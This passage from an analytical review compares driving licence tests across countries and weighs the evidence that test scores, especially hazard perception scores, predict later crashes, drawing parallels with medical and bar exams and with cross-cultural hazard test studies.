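The right-hand column lists missing evidence, but a driver may still have the skill. A British learner may have practised on motorways for weeks, and the Mississippi teenager may be the best driver of the five.

A pass can also permit different things in places with similar tests. Northern Ireland uses the same theory pass marks as Great Britain, but it brought in the UK's first graduated licensing scheme in October 2026, as Jervis reported in *Extra restrictions on young drivers as UK's first graduated licence scheme launches*. Young drivers there now face restrictions after they pass, so their test has to support a narrower permission at first than the test in Great Britain does.

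### Why pass marks and pass rates cannot rank difficulty

Judged by its pass mark, Greece's theory test looked stricter than Florida's in 2014. A Greek learner could get only one question wrong out of 30, while a learner in Florida could miss 10 out of 40. If the questions were equally hard and a learner had a 90% chance of getting each one right, that learner would have an 18% chance of passing in Greece and a better than 99% chance in Florida.

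If the Greek questions were easier, so that the learner had a 98% chance on each, and the chance on each Florida question were only 70%, the learner would have an 88% chance of passing in Greece and a 31% chance in Florida. Florida's test, which looks lenient, would then be much harder to pass, even though the pass marks are the same as before. Without data on the questions, nobody can tell which of these cases is closer to the truth.

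Spain, Portugal and Latvia come close to a natural experiment. In the survey by Genschow and colleagues, all three set 30 equally weighted questions, allowed 30 minutes and required 27 correct answers. About 80% of candidates passed in Latvia, 56% in Portugal and between 30 and 45% in Spain. These figures are consistent with either harder questions or less prepared learners in Spain.

The choice of questions can matter a lot even within one country's exam. Corbière and colleagues collected French practice questions to test AI systems that read images. They kept only questions that require the picture, which tend to be the hardest, and six people with varying driving experience answered 240 of them. Their average was 71.7%, far below the 87.5% that the real exam requires. The same answers scored 80.7% on a measure that gives credit for finding some of the correct options, so the nine-point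 gap comes entirely from the marking. Six people are too few to show how French drivers in general would do, and some may have forgotten the rules.

Pass rates on the road vary even more, from about 35% in Poland to 94% in Austria. A pass rate depends on the candidates and their training as well as on the test, so Austria's test is not necessarily the easiest. Norway passed about 80% of its candidates after a 60-minute drive, while France passed about 56% after a shorter one. The Norwegian candidates had already satisfied an instructor at every stage of training, so many weak drivers had probably improved or dropped out before the exam. Norway looks more lenient than Poland on the road test but stricter on the theory test, which about 52% passed in Norway and about 77% in Poland.

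Learners also choose when to take the test, within limits set by the rules and the queues. Ireland tightened those limits in autumn 2026, and learners who do not pass within seven years now have to start the process again (Cunningham, 2026, *Laws around learner drivers will get tighter this weekend*). *Loophole enabling drivers to stay on roads without taking test finally closed* (The Irish Times, 2026) reported that 73,000 learners were on their third or later permit, and that 35,000 of them had booked a test before the deadline. Some of these learners have driven for years and may pass easily, while others may have put off the test because they expected to fail. Ireland's pass rate could therefore rise or fall as they take the test, even if the test does not change.

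Long queues can have a similar effect. *Driving test wait times finally dip below 20 weeks* (Jervis) reports that British waiting times had only just fallen below 20 weeks in October 2026, from a peak of 24. A learner who gives up a slot may wait months for another, and so has a reason to take the test before feeling ready. But a learner who books early and practises throughout the wait may be better prepared than one who only had to wait a week.

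Retake rules make a licence even harder to interpret. Suppose a learner has a 30% chance of passing the road test on any attempt and does not improve. The chance of passing within five attempts is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. In 2022 Louisiana allowed two attempts a day, so this learner could make all five within three days. Rhode Island required a wait of at least 30 days after each fail, so the fifth attempt would come at least four months after the first, and most people would practise in that time. In Florida, five fails within a year led to a year's suspension of driving privileges. Two states with the same test and the same pass rate per attempt could therefore license rather different people.

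To compare difficulty properly, researchers would have to give both tests to the same people, or include some of the same questions in both.

### Whether the differences affect safety

None of these documents shows whether a longer drive, a closed track or a stricter rule on repeated errors prevents crashes. A 60-minute test might catch dangerous habits that a 25-minute test misses, or it might just tire the candidates. The National Academies team warns that fatigue can cause errors that would not happen in normal driving. If driving skill is mostly general, two quite different tests could pass and fail nearly the same people.

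Written rules can also differ from practice. British examiners no longer share their test routes with driving instructors, but the team notes that instructors get to know the usual routes anyway. If a learner has practised on those routes, their test result shows less about how they drive on unfamiliar roads than the rules suggest.

The authorities seldom have evidence on these questions. The National Academies team concluded that US jurisdictions give little or no scientific justification for their tests, and that few have published an evaluation. They usually defended a test by saying that "this is how it has always been done" and that the public expects it. The review of OECD countries also found few published evaluations. Britain, for instance, added its vehicle safety questions after consulting on what people would like or expect to see in the test. The team thought a link with safety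 was plausible but found no specific evidence for one.

Twenty-eight states gave some rationale. The team compared these with a framework that divides the goals of driver education into four levels: handling the car, dealing with traffic, planning a journey sensibly, and understanding how habits and lifestyle affect driving. Ten states gave reasons at the first level only, and 18 reached the second. No state mentioned the other two, although a driver who handles the car well may still choose to drive while exhausted.

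The team made one exception to its verdict, for computer-based hazard perception tests. It found that these, unlike any particular set of manoeuvres, are linked to safety, and it recommended them for US states. The same project ran a trial of hazard training among learners in Washington state. Evidence of this kind comes from following people after they take a test, and comparing rules cannot replace it.

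A test can be useful even when evidence for it is lacking. It is common sense to test people on several types of real road, because that is where they will drive. The team agrees and recommends as wide a range of roads and situations as time allows. But common sense is little help with finer choices, such as whether to require three stops or four.

Authorities may not agree that the driving test is meant to identify safe drivers. In February 2023 the project convened a panel of experts, most of whom assumed that it was. A former state licensing official objected that the test determines whether people have the skills to operate a vehicle, which does not necessarily mean operating it safely. On this view, the agency should keep barriers low because a licence gives people access to work, shops and school. The panel agreed that a test could serve both purposes and that the safety threshold is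 a policy choice. The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators, which represents licensing agencies, publishes a model driver's manual in which only one of the 11 sections is about safe driving.

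## Exam results compared with later performance in the same place

A hazard perception score from abroad is of little use to a licensing authority if it doesn't predict later driving even in the country where the driver earned it. Nobody has checked this for most driving tests. Helman, Weekley and Marino (2025), in *Validation of CGI hazard perception clips*, know of only two hazard perception tests in official use whose scores independent researchers have compared with crashes, one in Great Britain and one in New South Wales, Australia. Such studies are slow and expensive because crashes are rare even among new drivers, so they typically need thousands of people and at least six to twelve months of driving.

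### The British hazard test and collisions

Britain added the hazard test in November 2002, during a six-year government study of people learning to drive. This timing let Wells and colleagues estimate the test's effect on collisions. The Department for Transport's *Cohort II* reports that the study began with 42,851 learners. More than 10,000 new drivers answered the survey six months after the road test, and just under 2,000 answered the one at three years.

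Their best-known result, from 2008, is a 17.4% fall in collision risk in the first year of driving. Helman, Grayson and Parkes (2010) reprint the figures in *How can we produce safer new drivers?* The 17.4% covers only collisions that happened on public roads, were not at low speed, and for which the driver accepted some of the blame. When the researchers also counted collisions of this kind for which the driver accepted no blame, the fall was 11.3%.

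Both estimates are uncertain. The researchers could be 95% confident only that the true fall was at least 3% in the narrower class and at least 0.3% in the wider one. The narrower class is worth examining because spotting hazards does little to help a driver who is hit from behind at a red light. But drivers reported their own collisions and judged their own blame, and people who have practised looking for hazards may judge blame differently.

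Kroll, Mackenzie and colleagues, in *Creating a hazard-based training and assessment tool for emergency response drivers*, cite a calculation that the 11.3% fall amounts to 1,076 fewer injury collisions and 8,535 fewer damage-only collisions a year, and saves nearly £90 million. If the true fall were 0.3%, the same calculation would give a saving of about £2.4 million.

Kroll and colleagues suggest that collisions may have fallen because the test kept the worst drivers off the road or because it made learners practise. If practice made everyone equally safer, collisions would fall even if high and low scorers crashed equally often, so the fall does not prove that scores predict who will crash.

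Wells and colleagues therefore also compared drivers by score. Those with 63 points or more had 15.6% fewer blameworthy collisions (lower bound 4.5%) than the lowest-scoring group, which the analysts represented by a score of 41, a failing score today. For the wider class of collisions, the difference was 9.4% (lower bound 0.9%). This is direct evidence that scores predict later collisions, although the effect is small for a gap of at least 22 points on a 75-point test.

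The Department for Transport warns that associations in the study are not necessarily causal. This matters less for predicting crashes than for deciding how to train drivers. If cautious people both score higher and crash less, the score still helps predict crashes, even if raising people's scores would not reduce them.

### New clips without new crash data

In 2015 the testing agency began replacing its filmed clips with computer-generated ones. The crash evidence came from the filmed clips, and for ten years nobody checked the new ones against crashes or even against driving experience. Helman, Weekley and Marino then showed 16 of the new clips, containing 18 hazards, to 105 people who had held a licence for at least ten years and to 73 learners. They scored each response as the percentage of the hazard's scoring window left when the person first pressed the button, so pressing as the window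 opened earned 100.

The experienced drivers averaged 55.6 and the learners 48.3. Experienced drivers responded to 86% of the hazards in time and learners to 84%, so the gap in scores came from how quickly they responded.

The learners did better than the experienced drivers on two of the 18 hazards. One of these scenes contained several unusual things, and learners averaged 44.6 on it, against 31.8 for the experienced drivers. The researchers speculate that learners recognised the combination from their training materials. If so, that item partly measures familiarity with the test, which would not help on the road.

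Driving experience is a reasonable but loose stand-in for safety. The experienced group was also 19 years older on average, and the study collected no crash data. The researchers recommend comparing candidates' scores with their later collisions. Until someone does, the best evidence for the British test is about clips that the agency has replaced.

### Two Australian states

In New South Wales, Boufous and colleagues (2011) linked young drivers' attempts at the hazard test and the road test to their later crashes. Helman, Weekley and Marino count this as one of two large studies that link an official hazard test to crashes.

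Queensland's results are harder to interpret. In June 2021 the state completely revised its hazard test and moved it to before people can drive alone. They had previously taken it between the two stages of the provisional licence, P1 and P2, when they were already driving alone. Newstead, Gao and Rampollard (2025), in *Review of Queensland's Learner Driver Program*, compared drivers who had completed the new test with drivers who had not. Those who had completed it had 11% lower odds of a crash in the first six months of P1, 30% lower in the next six, and 10% lower in the first year of P2.

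The benefit of an earlier test was not largest in the first months of driving alone, when one would expect it to be. The team's other analysis, which compared all new drivers with licensed drivers in their early thirties, has the same odd pattern. After the change, the odds of a crash were 9% higher in the first six months but 40% and 35% lower in the two later periods. The researchers advise caution about the result. The pandemic overlapped with the change, and they had no record of how much anyone drove. They compared people by whether they had completed the new test, so the study doesn't show whether high scorers crash less than low scorers.

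### A simulated drive in Ohio

A cleaner comparison comes from Ohio, where young people between July 2017 and December 2019 took a virtual driving assessment, a simulated drive on a computer, on the day they passed the road test. Walshe and colleagues (2023), in *Driving Skills at Licensure and Time to First Crash*, sorted 16,914 of these drivers, all under 25, into classes by how they drove in the simulation. They then looked up the drivers' police-reported crashes in records that, according to Carrier Management (2023), ran to mid-March 2020.

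Drivers in the best class had a crash risk 10% below average (95% confidence interval 6% to 13% below). Drivers in the worst class, those with major issues and dangerous behaviour, had a risk 11% above average (95% confidence interval 1% to 22% above). Crash risk was about 23% higher in the worst class than in the best (1.11 ÷ 0.90 = 1.23). These results held after the researchers adjusted for age, sex and neighbourhood wealth.

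That is useful for forecasting how groups will do, but hardly for deciding who should drive. If 100 of every 1,000 average new drivers crash within some period, about 90 would crash in the best class and 111 in the worst. Refusing licences to 1,000 people in the worst class would therefore stop 111 who would have crashed and 889 who would not.

Age at licensing mattered at least as much as the simulation did. People licensed at 18 had a crash risk 16% above average. A possible reason, described in *Licensing Examination and Crash Outcomes Postlicensure in Young Drivers* (Walshe, Romer and colleagues, 2022), is that Ohio requires driver education and training only for those under 18. In that study of 136,643 Ohio applicants, the 16- and 17-year-olds also did better on the licensing exams. But 18-year-olds may simply drive more, and the 2023 study did not measure how much anyone drove.

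The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Virtual driving assessment predicts risk of crashing for newly licensed teen drivers* (2023) discloses that Flaura Winston, one of the researchers, has an ownership interest in Diagnostic Driving, the company behind the assessment. Her interest is a reason to want a replication by another team, though the crash records came from the police.

### The trial in Washington State

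The National Academies project ran a randomised trial with 1,512 teenage learners in Washington State. One group received hazard training and the other a similar class session without it. Everyone was asked to take a hazard test before and after, and to install a phone app that recorded speeding, phone use and hard braking.

The training raised scores. The trained group went from 39% of questions correct to 63%, while the control group went from 38% to 40%. About two months later the averages were 58% and 43%, but only 210 people took that test. Both groups answered the same questions each time, with no time limit, so repetition alone cannot explain the trained group's much larger gain.

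The effect on driving was mixed. Phone use rose in both groups, but the rise was smaller in the trained group by about 17 events per 100 miles. Speeding fell in both groups, but the fall was smaller in the trained group by about two events per 100 miles. The project's summary mentions only the phone result, although the speeding result was proportionally larger, since learners averaged 114 phone events and 8 speeding events per 100 miles. The trained group started with more phone use and less speeding than the control group, so both changes brought the groups closer together. Some of this may have happened because the starting differences were partly due to chance.

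The National Academies team then used the app's data to sort learners into four levels of risk, from about 10 risky events per 100 miles to 71, and checked whether test results predicted the level. The hazard test had three kinds of question, about intersections, curves and the danger of running into the car ahead. Only the last kind predicted risk. Scoring ten percentage points higher on those questions was associated with about 17% lower odds of being in the riskiest group, a result that only just reached statistical significance. In a second model, which used all four levels, the reduction was 11% and the evidence was stronger. The intersection questions were the hardest, but they did not predict risk in either model.

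Washington's own road test was worse at predicting learners' risk level. The team took 312 learners for whom it had both app data and full exam sheets, and built a statistical model to predict the risk level from 122 scoring items. The model was right for 94% of the learners used to build it, but for only 23 (35.9%) of the 64 learners the team had held back.

The team compares this with the 25% expected from random guessing among four levels, which is too low a baseline. Twenty-five of the 64 learners were in the low-risk group, so guessing "low risk" every time would have been right 25 times, two more than the model.

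Grouping the items gave a more encouraging result. Learners who lost points for lane control and speed at intersections had 29% higher odds of being in a riskier group, and those who lost points for parallel parking and parking on a hill had 33% higher odds. The team wants other researchers to confirm these links before anyone relies on them. It also suggests that the test might predict so little because people avoid speeding and using their phones when an examiner is sitting beside them.

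The trial's outcomes did not include crashes. About a third of participants never installed the app. It could also record a passenger's trip as driving, and it could not distinguish a careless hard stop from a sensible one at a light that had just turned yellow. The National Academies team's recommendation of hazard tests seems reasonable given the British and Australian evidence as well, but the trial alone would be weak support for it.

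### Training that few people used

*Driver2020* (Helman and Weekley, 2024) reports a larger British trial, which recruited 16,214 learners aged 17 to 24 and randomly offered them hazard training, a logbook, a classroom course or nothing. In the hazard group, 769 people completed all the surveys, compared with 925 in the control group. The hazard group did not report fewer collisions in the first year than the control group.

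However, across the project's five interventions, only 3% to 16% of people engaged with what they were offered. If 16% of people used the training and it cut their collisions by 17.4%, collisions in the whole group would fall by about 2.8% (0.16 × 17.4), which a trial of this size could easily miss. By contrast, Helman, Weekley and Marino cite a finding that 96% of British candidates used materials to prepare for the compulsory hazard test. This fits the idea that the test improves safety mostly by making people practise.

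The learners who did use the training passed the theory test in fewer attempts and reported less speeding in their first three months. The speeding result is the opposite of Washington's, but it is self-reported, and people who choose optional training may be more careful anyway.

*A contemporary examination of the effect of driver training* describes another trial that may help. The plan is to assign 999 learners in Pennsylvania to professional lessons, online hazard training or an unrelated safety course, and to follow them for six months after they get a licence.

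### Skill, habits and experience

Even a perfect test of skill would leave much of a driver's risk unexplained. Helman, Grayson and Parkes distinguish skill (what a driver can do) from style (what a driver chooses to do). They cite an old American finding that licensed racing drivers had worse records on ordinary roads than other people. They also cite a survey of 7,075 drivers on a speed-awareness course, in which those with the worst sleep habits, which no licensing exam measures, were nearly three times as likely to have had a collision as those with the best. That difference is much larger than the one between high and low scorers on the hazard test.

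West and Hall (1998), in *Accident liability of novice drivers*, followed 809 young British learners. Instructors' ratings of skill, confidence and safety predicted who would pass the road test, as did hours of practice. The TRL report on the study suggests that some drivers have adequate skill but a high risk of accidents because of their motivation. It adds that examiners might be able to notice signs of this during the test.

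A score also goes out of date quickly. Helman, Grayson and Parkes describe a study of 911 American high-school students in which new drivers had 3.2 collisions per 10,000 miles in their first 250 miles alone, but only about 0.7 by 1,000 miles. A hazard score measures someone at the start of this steep improvement, so it is probably a weaker guide to how they drive after five years on the road.

Which test predicts best can also depend on the job. Kroll and colleagues describe an experiment that used film shot from fire engines on emergency training runs. In a hazard perception test, fire-engine drivers pressed the button sooner than ordinary drivers, but low-risk and high-risk fire-engine drivers were equally fast. A hazard prediction test, in which the video stops as a danger begins and the viewer says what happens next, did distinguish between the low-risk and high-risk drivers. One explanation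 for such results is that highly trained drivers see a danger early but don't press the button because they expect to avoid it easily.

### Why following only those who passed weakens a correlation

The lack of data on people who failed makes an exam look like a worse predictor than it is. Suppose ten candidates take a driving exam and, as an experiment, all of them are allowed to drive afterwards. The table gives each candidate's exam score and later safety rating, where 10 is the safest.

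| Candidate | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Later safety | 2 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 9 | 6 | 7 | 10 | 8 |

Across all ten drivers, the correlation between score and safety is very strong, at 0.82. If the pass mark is 6, only F to J may drive, and each of them is a safer driver than everyone who failed. But the correlation among those five is 0.20, so a researcher who saw only them might conclude that the exam is nearly useless.

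This is a fair reply to critics who cite weak correlations between exam scores and later performance among licensed people, because their data include only people who passed.

How much the reply is worth depends on the pass rate. If *r* is the correlation among all candidates and *u* is the spread of scores among those who passed, divided by the spread among everyone, the correlation among those who passed is

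$$r' = \frac{ru}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2u^2}}$$

Leaving out the candidates who failed weakens the correlation between exam scores and later safety, but only slightly when nearly everyone passes. Suppose the correlation is 0.5 among all candidates. Among those who pass, it is 0.33 if half pass, 0.40 if 80% pass and 0.47 if 97% pass. The National Academies cite 97% as the share of teenagers who pass the driving test within two attempts. These correlations assume that scores follow a bell curve, that the exam alone decides who gets in, and that safety rises with the score in a straight line, with the same scatter throughout.

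The reply also doesn't show that the exam works. Candidates A to E might all have been excellent drivers, and the correlation among F to J would still be 0.20. The formula accounts for the candidates who failed by assuming that the pattern above the pass mark continues below it, which is the point in dispute.

Some studies avoid the problem. In Ohio, people with major issues in the simulation still got a licence if they passed the road test, so the researchers could see how they drove, although the road test had already removed some weak drivers. Another way to avoid the problem is to compare drivers from before and after a new test, as in Britain.

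Correlations are also weak because crashes are rare and partly bad luck. Suppose 12% of the lower-scoring half of drivers crash in a year and 10% of the higher-scoring half do. The correlation between being in the lower half and crashing is only about 0.03. But 2,000 more people would crash among 100,000 lower-scoring drivers than among 100,000 higher-scoring ones, a difference many authorities would consider worth knowing.

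The same reasoning applies to the Washington project's recommendation to drop test items, such as overtaking, on which learners rarely lose points and which do not predict risk. Ninety-seven per cent of learners lost no points on overtaking, so scores on that item could hardly predict anything. Learners may do well at it because they know the examiner will check. The team does suggest keeping the basics as grounds for a penalty, which partly answers this objection.

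### Doctors, deaths and complaints

Medicine has better outcome data than driving because hospitals record deaths and regulators record complaints. *The Relationship Between Licensing Examination Performance and the Outcomes of Care by International Medical School Graduates* (Norcini et al., 2014) covers 60,958 hospital stays for heart attack or heart failure in Pennsylvania. The 2,525 doctors had all trained abroad but had taken the American licensing exam. Each extra point on its test of clinical knowledge was associated with a 0.2% lower risk of the patient dying, after adjustment for how ill the patient was and for differences between doctors and hospitals.

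Two doctors' scores typically differ by about 20 points, which corresponds to a relative difference of roughly 4% in their patients' risk of death. If 50 of every 1,000 such patients die, that is two fewer deaths. The effect is small for any one patient but large across a health system, and the researchers found it among doctors who had all passed the exam.

*Physician Scores on a National Clinical Skills Examination as Predictors of Complaints to Medical Regulatory Authorities* (Tamblyn and colleagues, 2007) followed 3,424 doctors in Ontario and Quebec for up to 12 years after they took a Canadian exam in which candidates examine actors who play patients. Doctors who scored two standard deviations lower on communication had a 38% higher rate of complaints that the regulator judged worth pursuing. The 20-point difference in the Pennsylvania example is only about one standard deviation, so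 the two percentages are not directly comparable.

*Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores With Patient Outcomes* (Gray and colleagues, 2024) compared specialist certification exam scores with supervisors' ratings for nearly 7,000 newly trained hospital doctors in the United States. Patients of doctors in the top quarter on the exam were about 8% less likely to die within seven days than patients of those in the bottom quarter. Doctors' overall ratings from their training programmes did not predict deaths. Certification is a step beyond a basic licence, but its exam is also a written test of knowledge and judgement.

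### Lawyers, ratings and discipline

The evidence for bar exams is weaker and more disputed. *Putting the Bar Exam to the Test* (Scott and colleagues, 2023) compared new Nevada lawyers' bar results with ratings of their effectiveness by supervisors, colleagues and judges. It found little relationship for either the multiple-choice part of the exam or the essays.

Everyone in the study had passed the exam, so some of the weakness in the link between scores and ratings is to be expected. The ratings may also be poor measures of legal work. In the study of hospital doctors, exam scores predicted deaths but ratings from training programmes did not. If supervisors' ratings of lawyers are similarly flawed, they would hide a real link between exam scores and performance. But nobody has a measure for lawyers comparable to a death rate, and defenders of the bar exam cannot assume that better data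 would support it.

Other researchers measure later performance by professional discipline. *The High Cost of Lowering the Bar* (Anderson and Muller, 2019) concluded that California lawyers with weaker bar exam results were more likely to be disciplined over their careers, and that a lower pass mark would probably lead to more misconduct. *Examining the California Cut Score* (Winick and colleagues, 2020) found that states with higher pass marks did not have less discipline.

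Both findings could be true, because the first is about differences between lawyers in one state and the second is about differences between states. States vary in how readily they punish lawyers, which could mask an effect of the pass mark. Discipline is also an imperfect measure of how well lawyers know the law, since they often face it for taking clients' money or ignoring their calls. Lawyers who practise alone are disciplined more often than those in large firms, so if weaker candidates more often end up practising alone, part of the link between bar scores and discipline may come from where they work.

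## One hazard test tried in several countries

The evidence that hazard perception scores predict collisions comes from Britain and Australia, two countries with fairly safe roads. The European Transport Safety Council has nevertheless recommended hazard perception training or testing for every licensing system in Europe. Researchers can check directly whether a test works elsewhere by showing the same clips to drivers from several countries.

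If the hazard test carries over, experienced drivers should outscore novices in every country. Equally skilled drivers from different countries should also get the same score, as measurement invariance requires.

### British and Malaysian drivers

*Cross-cultural effects on drivers' hazard perception* (Lim, Sheppard and Crundall, 2013) compared 98 drivers from the UK and Malaysia. People in both countries drive on the left and follow similar rules, but in 2010 Malaysia had 24 road deaths per 100,000 people and the UK had three. All the drivers watched 20 clips from each country. Half of the clips came in matched pairs that showed the same kind of hazard in both countries, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked bus. The rest showed hazards more typical of one country, such as a Malaysian motorcyclist pulling out from behind a truck into the path of the camera car.

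The drivers clicked when they saw a hazard developing and afterwards named the last hazard they had responded to. UK drivers spotted more hazards than Malaysian drivers and responded sooner. Experienced drivers did no better overall than novices in either country.

Drivers from both countries caught more of the hazards from their own country's roads when the researchers required a click at the right time. This advantage disappeared when the researchers accepted any hazard a driver could name afterwards.

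Lim and colleagues concluded that the Malaysian drivers scored lower because they needed to see more danger before they would call something a hazard, perhaps as a result of meeting so many hazards at home. Eye tracking showed that they looked at the hazards as soon as the UK drivers did. When drivers from either country failed to identify a hazard, they had looked at it in 96.5% of cases. The Malaysian drivers also made fewer extra clicks for each hazard they caught. But people can look at something without taking it in, so eye movements alone cannot prove this explanation.

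The same team then turned the 40 clips into a hazard prediction test, described in *A predictive hazard perception paradigm differentiates driving experience cross-culturally* (Lim, Sheppard and Crundall, 2014). Each clip stopped just before the hazard developed, and 77 drivers chose which of four events happened next. They had no time limit and did not have to decide whether the event was dangerous.

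This time experienced drivers from both countries did better than novices, but only on the UK clips. Even among Malaysian drivers, scores on clips of their own roads did not separate the two groups. One possible reason is that the Malaysian hazards were easier to predict. Drivers averaged 68.6% on the Malaysian clips and 61.7% on the UK ones, and the researchers suggest that the early signs of danger were more obvious in the Malaysian scenes.

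Malaysian drivers still scored lower than UK drivers overall. The test never asks about danger, so a reluctance to call things hazardous cannot explain the gap, and the Malaysian drivers may also have been worse at predicting. But the gap could instead be because most of the UK drivers had practised for the official hazard test, or because the answer options were in English. The researchers had tried to make the options clear enough for non-native speakers, but some of the Malaysians may still have found them harder to read.

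A different kind of test also suggests a gap in ability. In *Cross-cultural effects on detecting multiple sources of driving hazard*, Malaysian drivers were less accurate than UK drivers at a task that involved noticing when the car ahead slowed down while watching for hazards in side roads.

### The same 30 clips in three countries

The largest of these comparisons is by Ventsislavova, Crundall and colleagues, in *A comparison of hazard perception and hazard prediction tests* (2019). They filmed ten clips in each of China, Spain and the UK, in and around Beijing, Granada and Nottingham. Each clip contained one main hazard, and no hazards were staged. Extra cameras recorded what the driver would see in the mirrors, because the team had learned from filming in Malaysia that viewers who see only the road ahead get no warning of a motorcycle overtaking from behind.

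In the first experiment, 148 drivers from the three countries watched all 30 clips and clicked when they saw a hazard. A click counted if it came between the start of the hazard and the moment somebody acted to avoid a collision, a window that averaged 5.35 seconds. The drivers also rated the danger in each clip from 1 to 7.

| Drivers | Hazards caught | Average response time | Extra clicks per minute | Average danger rating |
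|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 70.1% | 3.62 seconds | 0.94 | 3.60 |
| Spanish | 80.3% | 2.97 seconds | 1.45 | 4.73 |
| UK | 85.4% | 2.25 seconds | 1.59 | 4.14 |

Experience made no difference to accuracy or speed, but nationality did. All three gaps in accuracy between nationalities were statistically significant, and the Chinese drivers did particularly badly on the UK clips. A driving test should produce the opposite result, separating experienced drivers from novices but not one nationality from another.

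For the second experiment, the researchers recruited 152 other drivers and cut each clip just as the hazard began to appear. The drivers typed what they thought would happen next, in their own language, and the team marked each answer right or wrong. Experienced drivers were right 50% of the time and novices 41%. The differences between the three nationalities were not statistically significant.

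The Chinese drivers again gave the lowest danger ratings, averaging 3.33, compared with 4.02 for UK drivers and 4.24 for Spanish drivers. They apparently understood what would happen next about as well as the others did, but considered it less dangerous.

Ventsislavova and colleagues conclude that the prediction test is "culturally agnostic" and better suited for export. But in their results, drivers generally predicted better on clips from their own country, although UK drivers did slightly better than Spanish drivers on the Spanish clips. The nationalities did equally well when the test had equal numbers of clips from each country. A licensing authority would probably film its test on local roads, which could put newcomers at a disadvantage even if they were just as skilled as local drivers.

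### Ability and threshold

The researchers' explanation is that a button press depends on both the ability to see a danger and the threshold for calling it one. Psychologists separate these with signal detection theory, which assumes that each scene gives the viewer a stronger or weaker impression of danger and that the viewer responds when the impression exceeds a personal threshold.

Suppose the impression averages 0 for harmless scenes and 2 for hazardous ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. Drivers J and K receive equally clear impressions. J presses the button when the impression is above 0.5, and K waits until it is above 1.5.

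| Driver | Threshold | Presses in hazardous scenes | Presses in harmless scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | 0.5 | 93.3% | 30.9% |
| K | 1.5 | 69.1% | 6.7% |

J catches more hazards, while K raises fewer false alarms. If half the scenes are hazardous, each of them judges 81.2% of scenes correctly. The usual measure of ability, or sensitivity, is

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

Here $H$ is the share of hazardous scenes in which the person responds and $F$ is the share of harmless ones. The function $z$ converts each share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. $z(H) - z(F)$ is 1.5 − (−0.5) = 2 for J and 0.5 − (−1.5) = 2 for K, so their ability is identical.

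British scoring would nevertheless favour J, because occasional wrong clicks lose no points. Candidates can therefore raise their scores just by calling more things hazards. In the first experiment, drivers who made more extra clicks also caught slightly more hazards, and some of those catches may have been luck.

Drivers with a high threshold also lose points because they click later. Suppose an examiner divided the average window of 5.35 seconds into five equal bands, worth five points down to one. Someone who always responded after 2.25 seconds, the UK average, would earn three points for each hazard, or 45 over 15 hazards. Someone who responded at the Spanish average of 2.97 seconds would earn the same. At the Chinese average of 3.62 seconds, they would earn two points for each hazard, or 30. With the British pass mark of 44, the UK and Spanish averages would just pass and the Chinese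 average would fail. A delay of less than a second and a half could therefore decide whether someone gets a licence, although this example does not predict real pass rates, since drivers vary from clip to clip and the estimated averages are imprecise.

An Israeli study tested the explanation more directly by including clips without hazards to measure false alarms. In Ventsislavova, Rosenbloom and colleagues, *An online hazard prediction test demonstrates differences* (2022), 74 drivers watched 26 clips from Tel Aviv, half of which contained signs of a real hazard. They decided whether there was a hazard, then chose what would happen next from four options. Drivers who were better at telling hazardous clips from safe ones predicted more accurately, but how readily they reported a hazard made no significant difference. When they had recognised that a clip contained a hazard, experienced drivers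 also outscored novices.

This study supports the claim that a prediction test mostly avoids the threshold problem, but all its participants came from one country, so it cannot show that thresholds differ between countries. Ventsislavova's *Evaluating Hazard Perception and Prediction Across Different Countries* describes better evidence for that difference, an experiment in which Chinese drivers reacted to hazards more slowly than German drivers.

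In the three-country experiment, UK drivers clicked sooner than Spanish drivers, even though the Spanish drivers gave higher danger ratings. Thresholds alone would predict the opposite, so they do not fully explain this result either. Practice for the official test may have given the UK drivers an advantage.

### Weaknesses in the three-country comparison

The most serious problem is that the button-press test did not distinguish novice from experienced drivers in Britain. On the UK clips, UK novices caught 87.2% of the hazards and experienced UK drivers caught 85.0%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The experiment therefore cannot show that a test which works at home stops working abroad. Ventsislavova Petrova's doctoral thesis, *Development of a cross-cultural hazard perception test* (2019), reports three earlier experiments that also found no difference between novice and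 experienced UK drivers.

The official test's computer-generated clips did separate experienced drivers from learners, but the experienced drivers in that study had held a licence for at least ten years. Ventsislavova and her colleagues required only one year with a licence and 600 miles of driving in the previous year, and their experienced UK drivers were 24 years old on average. These drivers may have had too little experience to score higher than newer drivers.

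The choice of clips could matter more than the choice of drivers. Of the variation that the researchers attributed to clips and drivers in the first experiment, 65% came from differences between clips and 35% from differences between drivers. A different set of ten British clips might have separated the novices from the experienced drivers.

UK novices have recently prepared for the official hazard test or are still preparing for it, which could hide the benefit of experience. Lim and colleagues raised this problem in 2013 and asked whether researchers can still use experience to validate hazard tests in the UK. But preparation for the British test cannot explain why experience made no difference among Chinese and Spanish drivers, or why Spanish drivers caught ten percentage points more hazards than Chinese drivers.

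The samples were small, with between 19 and 31 people in each combination of nationality and experience, and the groups were badly matched. In the prediction experiment, all 23 experienced UK drivers were women, compared with four of the 27 experienced Spanish drivers. The experienced Spanish drivers averaged about 20,000 miles a year, and the experienced Chinese and UK drivers about 5,500. Differences between nationalities could therefore be partly due to sex, age or amount of driving. The same imbalances could also have hidden a real national difference in prediction.

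With about 50 people per country, failing to find a difference is also weak evidence that there is none. But the researchers compared the two tests directly and found that nationality mattered significantly more in the button-press version, which supports their conclusion more strongly than the separate results do.

They also report that experience mattered significantly more in the prediction version. They give a test statistic of 168.0, which must be a misprint because all the interactions of this type together total only 76.7. The difference may still be real, but the published figure cannot support it.

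A more basic limitation is that the study used driving experience as a stand-in for safety. Only 14 drivers in the first experiment had been in a collision in the previous year, too few for a useful comparison. A test that separates experienced drivers from novices might still fail to identify the dangerous drivers in either group.

Evidence from Australia also shows that button-press tests can sometimes carry over. Lim and colleagues cite an experiment in which experienced Australian drivers responded faster than novices to footage of both Australian and British roads. The two countries have similar traffic laws, road layouts and crash rates, which makes this an easy case, but also the kind in which a licensing authority might consider using another country's test.

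### Tests made for local roads

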